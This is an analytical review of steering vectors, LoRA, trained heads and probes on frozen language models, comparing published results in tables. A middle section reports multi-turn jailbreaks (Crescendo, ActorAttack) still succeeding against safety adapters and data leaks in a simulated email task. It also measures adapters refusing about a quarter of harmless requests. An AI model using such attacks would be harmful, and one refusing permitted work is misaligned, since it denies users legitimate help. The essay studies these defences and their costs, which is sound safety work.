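Steering vectors usually target one behaviour. In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) tested whether low-rank corrections to the hidden states could replace LoRA for ordinary training. They placed corrections of rank 128 at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared them with LoRA at rank 16 on the query and value matrices of every layer. The two methods had similar numbers of trainable parameters. The tasks were training on code and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

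| | Original model | LoRA | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | None | 2.18 million | 2.39 million |
| Perplexity on code | 5.34 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Perplexity on general instructions | 29.54 | 6.74 | 7.50 |
| Preference accuracy | 0.55 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. LARA was slightly better on code and LoRA on general instructions. Their preference accuracy differed by only three of the 256 test pairs. LARA's DPO loss was higher, at 0.763 against LoRA's 0.666. In the standard form of this loss, an untrained module scores ln 2, or 0.693, so LARA probably missed some pairs by a wide margin.

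The result supports rough parity between LARA and LoRA on these two tasks, for one model of 1.5 billion parameters stored in 8-bit form. Ekin and colleagues compared LARA with only one placement of LoRA, and they didn't run any of the generated programs. Low perplexity on code shows that the module learned the training distribution, but not that the model writes better programs.

At γ = 0, the model is unchanged. Code perplexity was 1.71 at γ = 1, 7.31 at γ = 2 and 219 at γ = 3. A correction at a single layer was less effective at γ = 1, with a perplexity of 1.96, but rose only to 5.51 at γ = 3. Ekin and colleagues present this adjustable strength as something LoRA lacks, but that is true only of a merged adapter. An unmerged LoRA update can also be multiplied by any number.

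They also kept seven sets of corrections in memory at once. A linear router with about 11,000 weights reads a hidden state and blends the corrections for each token, so it is a control head that acts by changing the model's computation. The six sets trained by ordinary fine-tuning kept 87 to 99 per cent of the performance they had when used alone, measured by perplexity. Together, the seven sets added 33 MB, whereas seven full copies of the model would take 21.6 GB, but seven unmerged LoRA adapters of the same size would save about as much space.

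### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used both kinds of module to make models safer. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the principles the models should follow. A second set of documents came from a handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. On each set they trained a gated correction and a rank-4 LoRA adapter. They then subtracted the module trained on the handbook from the one trained on the constitution, to remove effects of tone and format that both sets shared. For the gated corrections f, the result is

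h′ = h + α[f_constitution(h) − f_handbook(h)]

The training documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Lowet and Kurzeja trained the modules on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and attached them to the instruction-tuned version without further training. The percentages in the table are calculated from their reported changes, and those for the trained modules are averages over three training runs. Crescendo and ActorAttack are jailbreaks that build up over several turns. The leaks are of embarrassing information in a simulated email job.

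| Defence | Crescendo succeeds | ActorAttack succeeds | Leaks | Harmless requests refused | Coding tasks passed | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 95 | 39 | 5 | 46 | 78 |
| Safety prompt | 96 | 90 | 41 | 10 | 44 | 77 |
| Constitution prompt | 99 | 92 | 21 | 13 | 45 | 72 |
| Refusal vector | 91 | 88 | 8 | 15 | 44 | 77 |
| Gated correction, handbook only | 99 | 88 | 15 | 4 | 37 | 45 |
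| Gated correction, difference | 84 | 51 | 3 | 26 | 38 | 65 |
| LoRA, difference | 75 | 59 | 3 | 24 | 25 | 64 |

The difference modules worked much better than prompts or a refusal vector against the gradual jailbreaks, but at least half of those attacks still succeeded. Results also varied between training runs, with the gated version reducing Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points in one run and 28.2 in another.

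The side effects are large. Both difference modules refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in this test, and the LoRA version cut the model's coding score by nearly half. Lowet and Kurzeja call the side effects moderate, which seems to understate them. Scores on knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than 5 points on average.

The drop in leaks may also be partly a side effect of worse tool use, because a leak counts only if the model carries it out through a tool call. The gated correction trained on the handbook reduced leaks from 39 to 15 per cent, while correct tool calls on a separate test fell from 78 to 45 per cent. Damage to tool use can't be the whole explanation, though, because the refusal vector reduced leaks to 8 per cent and hardly affected tool calls.

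### Steering compared with prompting

In these experiments, prompts did about as well as the trained modules against single-turn jailbreaks, but they became less effective when the attack came long after the system prompt. When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of an old book between the two, the prompted model eventually did worse than the unprompted one given the same text, while modules that act at every token kept working.

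For everyday control over what a model writes about, prompting is still hard to beat. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant to the request and being fluent. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

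| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Gated correction at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Several trained methods made the models express the concept more strongly than the prompt did. But on both models, every steering method that was more effective than the prompt also did more damage when eleven measures of side effects were weighted equally. The plain difference of averages, the easiest vector to make, was worse than the prompt on all three scores in the table.

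*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which proposed this kind of gated correction, reports more favourable results. In its tests, the method compares well with prompting on AxBench, a steering benchmark, and on giving a model a persona, but prompting does better on complex instructions. The results probably differ mostly because the comparisons count different effects, since AxBench covers few side effects. Neither comparison tests whether steering makes a model's decisions more accurate.

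### How much reasoning steering can recover

One ambitious use of steering is to make a base model, which has had only its initial training, reason like a version trained for reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained 5 to 15 vectors per model for steps such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. The base model wrote the solution. The reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model's activations wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens.

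This closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. On a set of 500 competition problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 81.8 per cent with a reinforcement-trained reasoning model, which itself scored 95.8 per cent. With an imitation-trained reasoning model, which scored 97.5 per cent, accuracy rose from 61.0 to 66.4 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform.

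In the four reinforcement-trained pairs, steering was applied to only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with random ones in two of these pairs, both base models did worse than with no steering, so the choice of vectors matters. But the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model throughout to determine where to intervene and which vector to use, and anyone who can run it could use its answers instead. The experiment is informative about what training changes, but it isn't a low-compute way to get a better reasoner.

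Vectors trained directly on a reasoning task don't need a second model at run time. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a single trained vector at one layer often recovers a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. How the vector is found may matter a great deal. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning model go back and reconsider, but no such vector had that effect on the base model.

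### Unchanged weights, changed computation

*ChronoState* (2026), which feeds elapsed time into a language model through small trained modules, describes its system as "a frozen-backbone model, not a fully frozen model". The distinction applies to every module in this section, because each one leaves the stored weights unchanged but changes the hidden states and potentially every later word.

Like a read-only head, a module that writes into the activations is small, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But it can change the backbone's own answers, which a read-only head cannot do. It can also make the model worse at tasks that nobody considered during training, as the constitutional adapters did with coding. Safety tests of the original model therefore don't cover the steered model, and a developer has to repeat them at the steering strength that will be used.

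A gate narrows the problem, because the computation is identical to the original model's wherever the module adds exactly zero. A read-only head could also decide once per request whether to switch a module on, and requests with the module off would get the original model's behaviour. Switching the module off halfway through a conversation doesn't immediately restore that behaviour, because models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them. The earlier edits continue to affect the text until the program recomputes those results.

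Modules that write to the activations can also disturb control heads on the same backbone. If a head computes w·h + c and a steering vector adds αv to h at that layer, the score changes by α(w·v) even if the request is the same. A cut-off chosen on the original model may then be wrong, so the head needs recalibrating, and possibly retraining, with the module switched on.

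## Control heads compared with fine-tuning

A fair comparison of a control head with fine-tuning uses the same backbone, labels and test tasks for both, and puts similar effort into tuning each. Otherwise, one method may win only because it had a better backbone or a better training recipe. Fine-tuning can change how well a model writes a tool call as well as how often it makes one, so the score should cover both. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this standard, and its results are the least favourable to heads.

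### Fine-tuned models on When2Call

Ghasemabadi and colleagues compared their resolution head, which chooses between asking, calling a tool and declining, with two models that Ross and colleagues had fine-tuned on When2Call. The fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 48.1 and 49.4, and several frozen models with a head scored about the same or higher. But the fine-tuned models are 4B and 8B versions of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, while the heads are attached to other, newer models. The 4B Qwen-VL model scored 48.7 without a head, so the choice of underlying model alone could explain the result.

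Ross and colleagues also trained stronger versions using reward-aware preference optimization on pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong. Ghasemabadi and colleagues leave these versions out of their table. In the table below, each Minitron model's starting score is its score after training on other tool-calling data.

| Model and method | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2B, head | 37.3 | 49.0 | +11.7 |
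| Qwen-VL-4B, head | 48.7 | 52.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, head | 43.5 | 54.5 | +11.0 |
| Minitron 4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 29.7 | 48.1 | +18.4 |
| Minitron 4B, preference training | 29.7 | 51.0 | +21.3 |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.9 | 49.4 | +17.5 |
| Minitron 8B, preference training | 31.9 | 52.4 | +20.5 |

Training the weights brought larger gains, but the Minitron models started lower and had more room to improve. The final accuracies are close, at 65 to 70 per cent with a head and 69 to 70 per cent with preference training. These figures don't show which method would do better on the same model.

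Preference training seems well ahead in a second set of scores, but the higher scores may come from a change in averaging. Ross and colleagues also let the models answer freely and had GPT-4-Turbo classify the answers, which gave the preference-trained models F1 scores of 64.3 and 66.1. They suggest that the multiple-choice version underestimates these models because it depends on the exact wording of the options. But GPT-4o has an F1 of 61.3 and an accuracy of 61.3 per cent on the free-answer test, which suggests that the average no longer includes direct answering, the category that is never correct. Leaving it out raises the highest possible score from 75 to 100. On that scale the multiple-choice score of 51.0 would be 68, so the higher free-answer scores may not represent any improvement.

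A fine-tuned model also writes the follow-up question or refusal itself. A head only selects the action, so the program still has to get the backbone to write a suitable reply. The F1 score does not reflect this difference.

### Fine-tuning on when to call a tool

Sun and colleagues compared their probe with fine-tuning on the same backbones, labels and 900 training tasks. If the model had solved a task without tools, the training target was its own direct answer. If it had failed, the target was a complete run with tools, including the call, the tool's response and the final answer. They trained every weight for two passes over these examples. Each cell gives accuracy and the number of tool calls on the 2,250 test tasks, with the probe's threshold at 0.5.

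| Model | Untouched | Full fine-tuning | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2%, 2,709 | 91.0%, 2,211 | 88.3%, 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 2,118 | 91.3%, 2,140 | 88.5%, 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5%, 3,708 | 81.7%, 3,777 | 69.7%, 2,381 |

Fine-tuning made all three models more accurate, but only the smallest one made clearly fewer calls. For that model, fine-tuning looks like the better choice, since it was 2.7 points more accurate than the probe with only 83 more calls. On the Llama model, the probe saved many calls but was 12 points less accurate than fine-tuning, mostly because the model responded badly to the inserted sentence.

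For Qwen3-4B, the better method depends on how much accuracy a user would give up to avoid a call. At a threshold of 0.3, the probe gave 90.4 per cent accuracy with 0.76 calls per task, compared with 91.3 per cent and 0.95 calls after fine-tuning. The probe therefore made 0.19 fewer calls per task and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, so it is better if avoiding 100 calls is worth more than about five correct answers. A user can also change the probe's threshold later. Sun and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model at a single setting, though they could have adjusted it by applying a threshold to the model's probability of starting a call.

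More training data did not help. With 6,000 examples, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B gave 90.0 per cent accuracy and 0.998 calls per task, and LoRA at rank 16 gave 89.6 per cent and 0.937 calls. The model without fine-tuning makes 0.941 calls per task.

Fine-tuning had surprisingly little effect on the number of tool calls. Direct answers were right on about 46 per cent of tasks, averaged over the six models in the study, so a large share of the training targets must have shown the model answering without a tool. The training objective is one likely reason for the small effect. The loss covers every token the model writes, but the choice between text and a tool call depends on the first few, so in a 200-token solution the decision may account for only one or two terms in the loss. Preference training would contrast the right action with a wrong one directly, but Sun and colleagues didn't try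 it. They say their results don't rule out better objectives or other fine-tuning settings.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also matters. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, reinforcement learning, and a combination of the two across several datasets and model sizes. LoRA had the highest accuracy in 15 of 18 settings and consistently beat full fine-tuning. The study tested choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, so it doesn't show that LoRA is better at deciding whether to call a function. But it does suggest that full fine-tuning on 900 examples is a weak baseline for the probe.

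### A predictor that reads every layer

*InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to answer multiple-choice questions from the hidden states of a frozen Llama-3-70B. The network takes the last prompt token's hidden state at all 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per layer. It reduces each layer's numbers to 32, combines the 80 layers into 8, and maps the resulting 256 numbers to the answer options. The network has about 264,000 weights, not counting normalization.

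They compared it with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the backbone compressed during training. They also tested a regression on the model's answer scores, which is close to a threshold correction, and a small network that reads only the final layer.

| Dataset | Model's answer | Regression on answer scores | Network on final layer | Network on all layers | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra | 36.5% | 36.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
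| HellaSwag, likely continuations | 82.2% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% | 95.5% |
| LogiQA, logic | 64.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| CosmosQA, reading | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| MedMCQA, medicine | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 89.8% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 73.9% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 75.0% |

On AQuA the network achieved 89 per cent of QLoRA's gain, compared with between 6 and 47 per cent on the other five datasets. A threshold correction gained almost nothing on AQuA, so the output rows seem to miss usable information there. But the network had 68,226 training questions from the same dataset, enough to learn a good deal about such problems itself.

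Chételat and colleagues report that the network achieved 35 per cent of QLoRA's gain with 16 per cent of the computation. AQuA accounts for much of the network's average gain. Over the other five datasets, the network gained an average of 2.0 points, about a quarter of QLoRA's 7.6. The paper describes the QLoRA results as an upper bound on performance, but to limit the computation, the researchers used the lowest possible rank, default settings and only three passes over the data. A higher rank or longer training could well improve those results and widen the gap.

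The gains were largest on the datasets where the original model had the smallest margin between its two most probable answers. A developer could therefore check these margins before collecting labels. If they are large on most questions, this kind of head will probably add little.

A badly fitted head can also make results worse. A logistic regression on the final hidden state raised accuracy on AQuA to 44.1 per cent but lowered it on the other five datasets, including by 8 points on MMLU. In principle such a regression could match the model's accuracy by copying its output rows, but with 8,192 inputs and limited examples, it probably fitted accidental patterns in the training questions.

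### Training only the output rows

When a model picks a lettered option, the rows of its output matrix for those letters already work as a linear head. Chen and colleagues tested how much retraining only those rows helps. In Qwen3.5-9B, they trained the 26 rows for the letters A to Z, about 106,000 parameters, and froze everything else. For comparison, they trained a LoRA adapter with about 40 million parameters on the same data.

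The head was tuned over 120 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training length, while LoRA was trained with one fixed recipe, so the tuning favoured the head. The table shows accuracy before training and the change in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Untuned | Output rows only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight human-labelled sources used in development | 66.1% | +0.1 | +5.6 |
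| Decisions in business workflows | 63.5% | +1.3 | +8.7 |
| Newly written decision rules | 52.5% | −0.2 | +13.6 |
| Eight other human-labelled sources | 69.4% | +0.1 | +5.6 |

None of these tests shares its sources with the training data. With a smaller training set that left out the synthetic decision tasks, the head gained at most 0.7 points on any of them, while LoRA still gained between 3.4 and 12 points. More tuning would be unlikely to close this gap, because the head's validation accuracy levelled off near 72.8 per cent across the 120 settings, compared with 71.8 per cent for the untuned model and 77.1 per cent for LoRA.

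The head reduced the expected calibration error on the human-labelled development sources from 17.1 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. Most of this improvement doesn't require a head, because dividing the untuned model's logits by a single fitted number reduced the error to 6.5 per cent. LoRA with the same correction reached 2.7 per cent and was also more accurate.

Chen and colleagues note that they tested only one backbone and that a small nonlinear network might do better than their linear head. They also ran this comparison after the main study and treat its test results as descriptive. The result is still not easy to dismiss, because both methods used the same backbone, data and tests, and the gap on the new rules is almost 14 points.

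### How much larger models gain from training

The same paper argues that pretraining already supplies most of what these decisions require. In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues measured five sizes of Qwen3.5 before and after LoRA training. All the models chose an option in a single pass, without written reasoning.

| Model size | Untuned | One sixteenth of the data | All the data | Untuned as a share of tuned |
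|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 50.9% | 60.8% | 66.7% | 76% |
| 2B | 59.9% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 82% |
| 4B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 90% |
| 9B | 76.0% | 81.2% | 81.9% | 93% |
| 27B | 84.3% | Not tested | 86.6% | 97% |

The gain from training shrinks from 15.8 points to 2.3 as the models grow. Either method therefore offers less improvement on such tasks when the backbone is already capable. The results come from one run per size, an older training recipe, and training data that partly matched the tests.

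The shares in the last column also overstate how well the untuned models do, because guessing earns part of the score. If guessing got 35 per cent right, the smallest model would have half of the tuned model's accuracy above chance, and the largest would still have about 96 per cent. On the newly written rules, which were harder, the untuned 9B model reached 79 per cent of the accuracy of the version trained with LoRA on the larger data mixture.

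Chen and colleagues conclude that training mainly adapts how the model reads out a decision and adds little new knowledge. The small amount of data needed supports this. In the four smaller models, a sixteenth of the training data, about 2,700 examples, gave 62 to 88 per cent of the full gain. Models of 4 billion parameters or more did not need the full learned update either, since shrinking it to 65 per cent of its size raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

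However, if a linear head could read the decision from the final hidden state, the retrained output rows should have found it. More likely, the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't combine it at the last position. LoRA can change the layers that do this, unlike a head attached after them.

### Why heads succeed in some experiments and fail in others

The experiments differ in more than the method of training:

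| Study | Answer options | What the head reads | Test tasks | Head compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemabadi and colleagues, resolution head | Fixed | A middle layer, over the generated answer | Same benchmark as training | Similar scores on different backbones |
| Sun and colleagues | Fixed | All layers, last prompt token | Same environments as training | Fewer calls, lower accuracy |
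| Chételat and colleagues | Listed in the prompt | All layers, last prompt token | Same datasets as training | 6 to 89% of the gain |
| Chen and colleagues | Listed in the prompt | Final layer, last prompt token | New sources and rules | Almost none of the gain |

Whether the options are fixed affects what a linear head can learn. Suppose a program sorts customer messages, and one number t in the hidden state is high when a customer wants a refund. If the head has a permanent output for "refund", it can learn to give t a large weight. If the prompt instead lists the options, with "refund" as A in one prompt and C in the next, t is equally high for both prompts and doesn't indicate which letter is right. A linear head can then succeed only if the backbone has already matched the message to the list and stored the matching letter. Chen and colleagues shuffled the options during training, so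 their head had to rely on this matching. LoRA can improve the matching itself because it changes the earlier layers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Chételat and colleagues also listed the options in the prompt and still gained more than 10 points on AQuA. Reading all the layers accounts for some of that gain. But their logistic regression on the final layer still gained 7.6 points on AQuA, even though it was a linear head on one layer, like the one that failed for Chen and colleagues. The most plausible remaining difference is that Chételat and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so the head could learn patterns that hold for that kind of problem. Llama-3-70B is also a much larger model, and no experiment separates the two factors.

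The choice of layer matters, but probably less than the kind of decision. Sun and colleagues trained probes for tool necessity on all layers, a middle layer and the last layer of each model. AUROC was 0.89–0.96 with all layers, 0.84–0.92 with the middle layer and 0.86–0.93 with the last, so a head on the last layer alone still predicted tool necessity well. The resolution head did better on the middle layer than on the final one, but that difference was also small compared with the 14-point gap in the experiment on newly written rules.

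Chételat and colleagues give two main reasons why earlier layers might help. Information may reach the last layer in a form that suits text prediction but is inconvenient for a classifier, and some of it may be lost on the way. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and each head contributes 128 numbers. Keeping them all separate would take 655,360 dimensions, but the hidden state has only 8,192. Some loss is therefore likely, though it may not include anything important, since many contributions may overlap or repeat each other.

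What the decision is about may matter most. Whether a model can answer a question by itself is a fact about that model, and signs of it, such as the difficulty of the task or the familiarity of a name, can appear in the hidden states as a by-product of reading the question. A head only has to turn these signs into a rough score. With a new rule about discounts or deadlines, however, the backbone has to do the calculation before any head can read the result.

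Freezing has another advantage when the labels describe the model's own ability, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning can change which tasks the model solves, so some labels may be out of date by the end of training. With a frozen backbone, the labels stay valid as long as the prompt and the generation method stay the same.

No experiment here trains both LoRA and a head directly on labels for whether a model needs help, then compares them. Such a test would take little work, because When2Tool already has the labels. It would show whether the probe saves calls better than fine-tuning because it uses the frozen hidden states or because Sun and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models a weak training objective.

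### Training a head and the backbone together

A new head can be combined with fine-tuning of the backbone. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained a linear scoring head together with a LoRA adapter. Their method puts each candidate answer in its own text, runs the model on it, and computes one score from the final hidden state. For Qwen3-0.6B, the head has 1,024 weights. The loss compares the scores of all the candidates for a question, so the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

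For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters in the usual way, with all the options listed in the prompt and the correct letter as the target. The table gives accuracy on three common-sense tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out which noun fits a blank) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

| Model | HellaSwag, head and letter | WinoGrande, head and letter | PIQA, head and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
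| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.0% and 78.5% | 70.8% and 67.8% | 77.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.8% and 89.3% | 78.2% and 77.5% | 85.0% and 82.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.2% and 93.9% | 87.2% and 87.2% | 89.7% and 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% and 95.5% | 89.5% and 89.3% | 91.2% and 92.1% |

The head raised the smallest model's score by 2.5 to 3.1 points. For models with 4 billion parameters or more, no difference was statistically significant. The head also raised the smallest model's score by 2.2 points on one set of science questions, but made no significant difference on a second set at any model size.

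Most of the improvement over the untouched model came from fine-tuning with LoRA rather than the head. On HellaSwag, Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.6 per cent when asked for a letter, which is close to guessing. LoRA with letters raised this to 78.5 per cent, and replacing the letters with a scoring head added 2.5 points. The head may not be responsible for even those points, because the two methods also present the options differently. A very small model may struggle to connect an answer with its letter, and scoring each candidate separately removes that step. Separate scoring also needs one pass per candidate, so a question with four options takes four passes.

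Sood and Savelka's results suggest that for small models, the output format makes a difference of a few points once the backbone has been trained for the task. The results can't show how much a head would achieve alone, because Sood and Savelka don't train the head on a frozen backbone.

They also found that the trained skill depended on the head. When they removed the head from Qwen3-1.7B and scored the candidates through the ordinary output layer, accuracy fell from 90.8 to 59.2 per cent on HellaSwag and from 85.0 to 70.2 per cent on PIQA. Before any training, scoring candidates by their probability gave 44.6 and 72.5 per cent, though possibly with a different adjustment for length. The ordinary output layer had therefore gained little from the training on HellaSwag and nothing on PIQA, but the results are not clear evidence of damage.

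### Cost, storage and side effects

On large models, training a head takes much less time than fine-tuning. Chételat and colleagues measured an average of 35 hours per dataset for their network and 308 hours for QLoRA on the same machine. For MMLU, the figures were 71 and 1,098 hours. Training a head requires the backbone to process each question only once, since the program can save and reuse the hidden states. Fine-tuning requires running the backbone again on every pass over the data and computing how each trainable weight should change.

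The difference matters less for small models. Sood and Savelka trained and evaluated each of their adapters in 12 to 16 hours on a single Nvidia L4, a modest GPU. Ross and colleagues used 64 H100 GPUs for three to four hours per model, but that training also taught two base models to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained their heads on a single GPU, but the backbones they used already had those abilities, so comparing their hardware with that of Ross and colleagues would be misleading.

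Storage rarely matters when choosing between a head and LoRA. At two bytes per number, Chen and colleagues' 26 output rows take 0.2 MB and their LoRA adapter takes about 80 MB. Both are far smaller than a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes 18 GB.

Heads have a clearer advantage when a system has to make several decisions about the same request. Any number of heads can read the hidden states from one pass through a frozen backbone. LoRA adapters trained separately for each decision change those states in different ways, so the backbone has to process the request again for each adapter. Training a single adapter on many kinds of decision, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the need for one per task, but the model still has to answer each question separately.

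Fine-tuning can also harm abilities related to the one it trains. Ross and colleagues measured how often their models wrote the right tool call on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and how often they avoided irrelevant tools.

| Model and training | Right call when a tool was needed | No call when tools were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B, other tool data only | 57.9% | 41.1% |
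| Minitron 4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Minitron 4B, preference training | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| Minitron 8B, other tool data only | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Minitron 8B, preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on When2Call made both models too reluctant to call tools. Preference training avoided this in the 8B model and reduced it in the 4B one. Ross and colleagues had added pairs in which the wrong response was a tool call with a missing or incorrect argument, to protect the ability to write calls. The large improvement with irrelevant tools is another side effect, but a welcome one.

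A head that blocked necessary calls would make the whole system too cautious in the same way. Ghasemabadi and colleagues don't test their resolution head on this kind of benchmark, so its effect on ordinary tool use is unknown.

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, LoRA's one visible drawback was a lower score on a public benchmark with 13 tasks. The version trained on the larger mixture fell from 73.7 to 71.6 per cent, while the head stayed at 73.8. The researchers attribute the drop to summary-rating tasks, where results varied a good deal between training runs.

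LoRA may already provide most of the protection against forgetting that a control head does. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained small, older models on one task after another with different shares of their weights frozen. Forgetting fell sharply once more than 95 per cent of the weights were frozen, but models with 86.5 or 93 per cent frozen still behaved much like fully fine-tuned ones. Training only the classifier gave results close to LoRA's. A head that only reads hidden states gives a stronger guarantee, which is worth having when the backbone's other outputs must stay exactly the same, for example because a developer has already tested them.

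## Whether a head still works on new tasks, prompts and models

Developers train a head on one set of tasks, with one prompt and one version of the backbone, but all three tend to change once a system is in use. A change can make the head rank cases less accurately, or it can shift all the scores relative to the cut-off without affecting the ranking.

Suppose a head flags harmful requests. Its scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 2. AUROC is 0.92, and a cut-off of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of harmless requests and 37 per cent of harmful ones. If an update to the backbone raises every score by 1, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the head now flags 9 per cent of harmless requests and 75 per cent of harmful ones. Moving the cut-off to 3.33 restores the old behaviour exactly. If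 the update had instead moved the two curves closer together, no cut-off could have restored that behaviour.

### New tasks

Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained two capability heads for Qwen3-VL-4B, one on visual mathematics alone and one on their full mixture of 120,000 examples. They tested both on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to locate items on a screen. The mathematics head had an AUROC of 0.62, and the full-mixture head had one of 0.84.

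The 0.84 mostly shows that it helps to train on the kind of task the head will face, because the training mixture includes several sources about screens, including one on locating interface elements. The paper presents the result as evidence that broad training produces a signal that transfers. Repeating the test without those sources would show how much transfers to an actually new task.

Calibration was poor even with the full mixture. The expected calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.59 for the mathematics head. Routing still worked on this benchmark at the usual cut-off of 0.8, probably because handing over a question the model had answered correctly adds expense but rarely lowers accuracy. Poor calibration would matter more for a head that decides when to withhold answers.

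Sun and colleagues tested their tool-necessity probe on held-out environments. In each of When2Tool's three categories, they trained it on three of the five single-step environments and tested it on all five. For every model, the trade-off between accuracy and tool calls stayed close to that of the original probe. The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't very demanding because three fifths of the test tasks came from environments used in training. A loss of 5 points on the two held-out environments would lower the average by only 2 points, and the published plot doesn't show those environments separately.

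They also applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B, without retraining, to six public question sets where the tool is a search engine. The table compares this probe with new probes trained on each set.

| Question set | AUROC, probe from When2Tool | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
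| Bamboogle | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This probe averaged an AUROC of 0.74 on these questions, close to the new probes' average of 0.77. Most of the drop from its 0.95 on When2Tool therefore seems to arise because failures on these questions are harder to predict, rather than because the probe fails to transfer. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the new probes' scores, because 225 examples were enough for 0.93 on When2Tool and most of the new probes had about 250.

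These figures cover only the ranking. The reductions in searches described earlier came from probes trained on each question set, so they don't show whether the old cut-off would have worked.

### New wording and new languages

Rewording a prompt mostly affects the threshold. In the logic experiment, the thresholds that Villuri and colleagues fitted on one phrasing transferred only partly to others, while the ranking transferred better. For Phi-3.5-mini, the margin's AUROC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across 18 combinations of phrasing, answer words and option order.

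A larger change of format can also make the ranking much less accurate, at least in a small model. When Villuri and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B the plain-text prompt they had used for its base version, margin AUROC fell from 0.89 with the chat format to 0.60. The 4B model stayed at 0.98.

These results are for the model's own margin. A trained head uses a different direction, so its scores may shift more or less than the margin when the wording changes. It would still be sensible to recalibrate the head's cut-off on a sample of real requests whenever someone edits the prompt template.

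A change of language seems to affect both a probe's threshold and its ranking. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) moves probes for what a model knows from one language to another. Shifting the hidden states by the average difference between two languages helped less than a fitted linear projection, which nearly closed the gap to the accuracy of a probe used in the language it was trained on. A fixed shift only moves a linear probe's threshold, so the projection's extra benefit suggests that the change of language also disturbed the ranking.

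### Longer inputs

The best-documented use of such heads in a commercial product is at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

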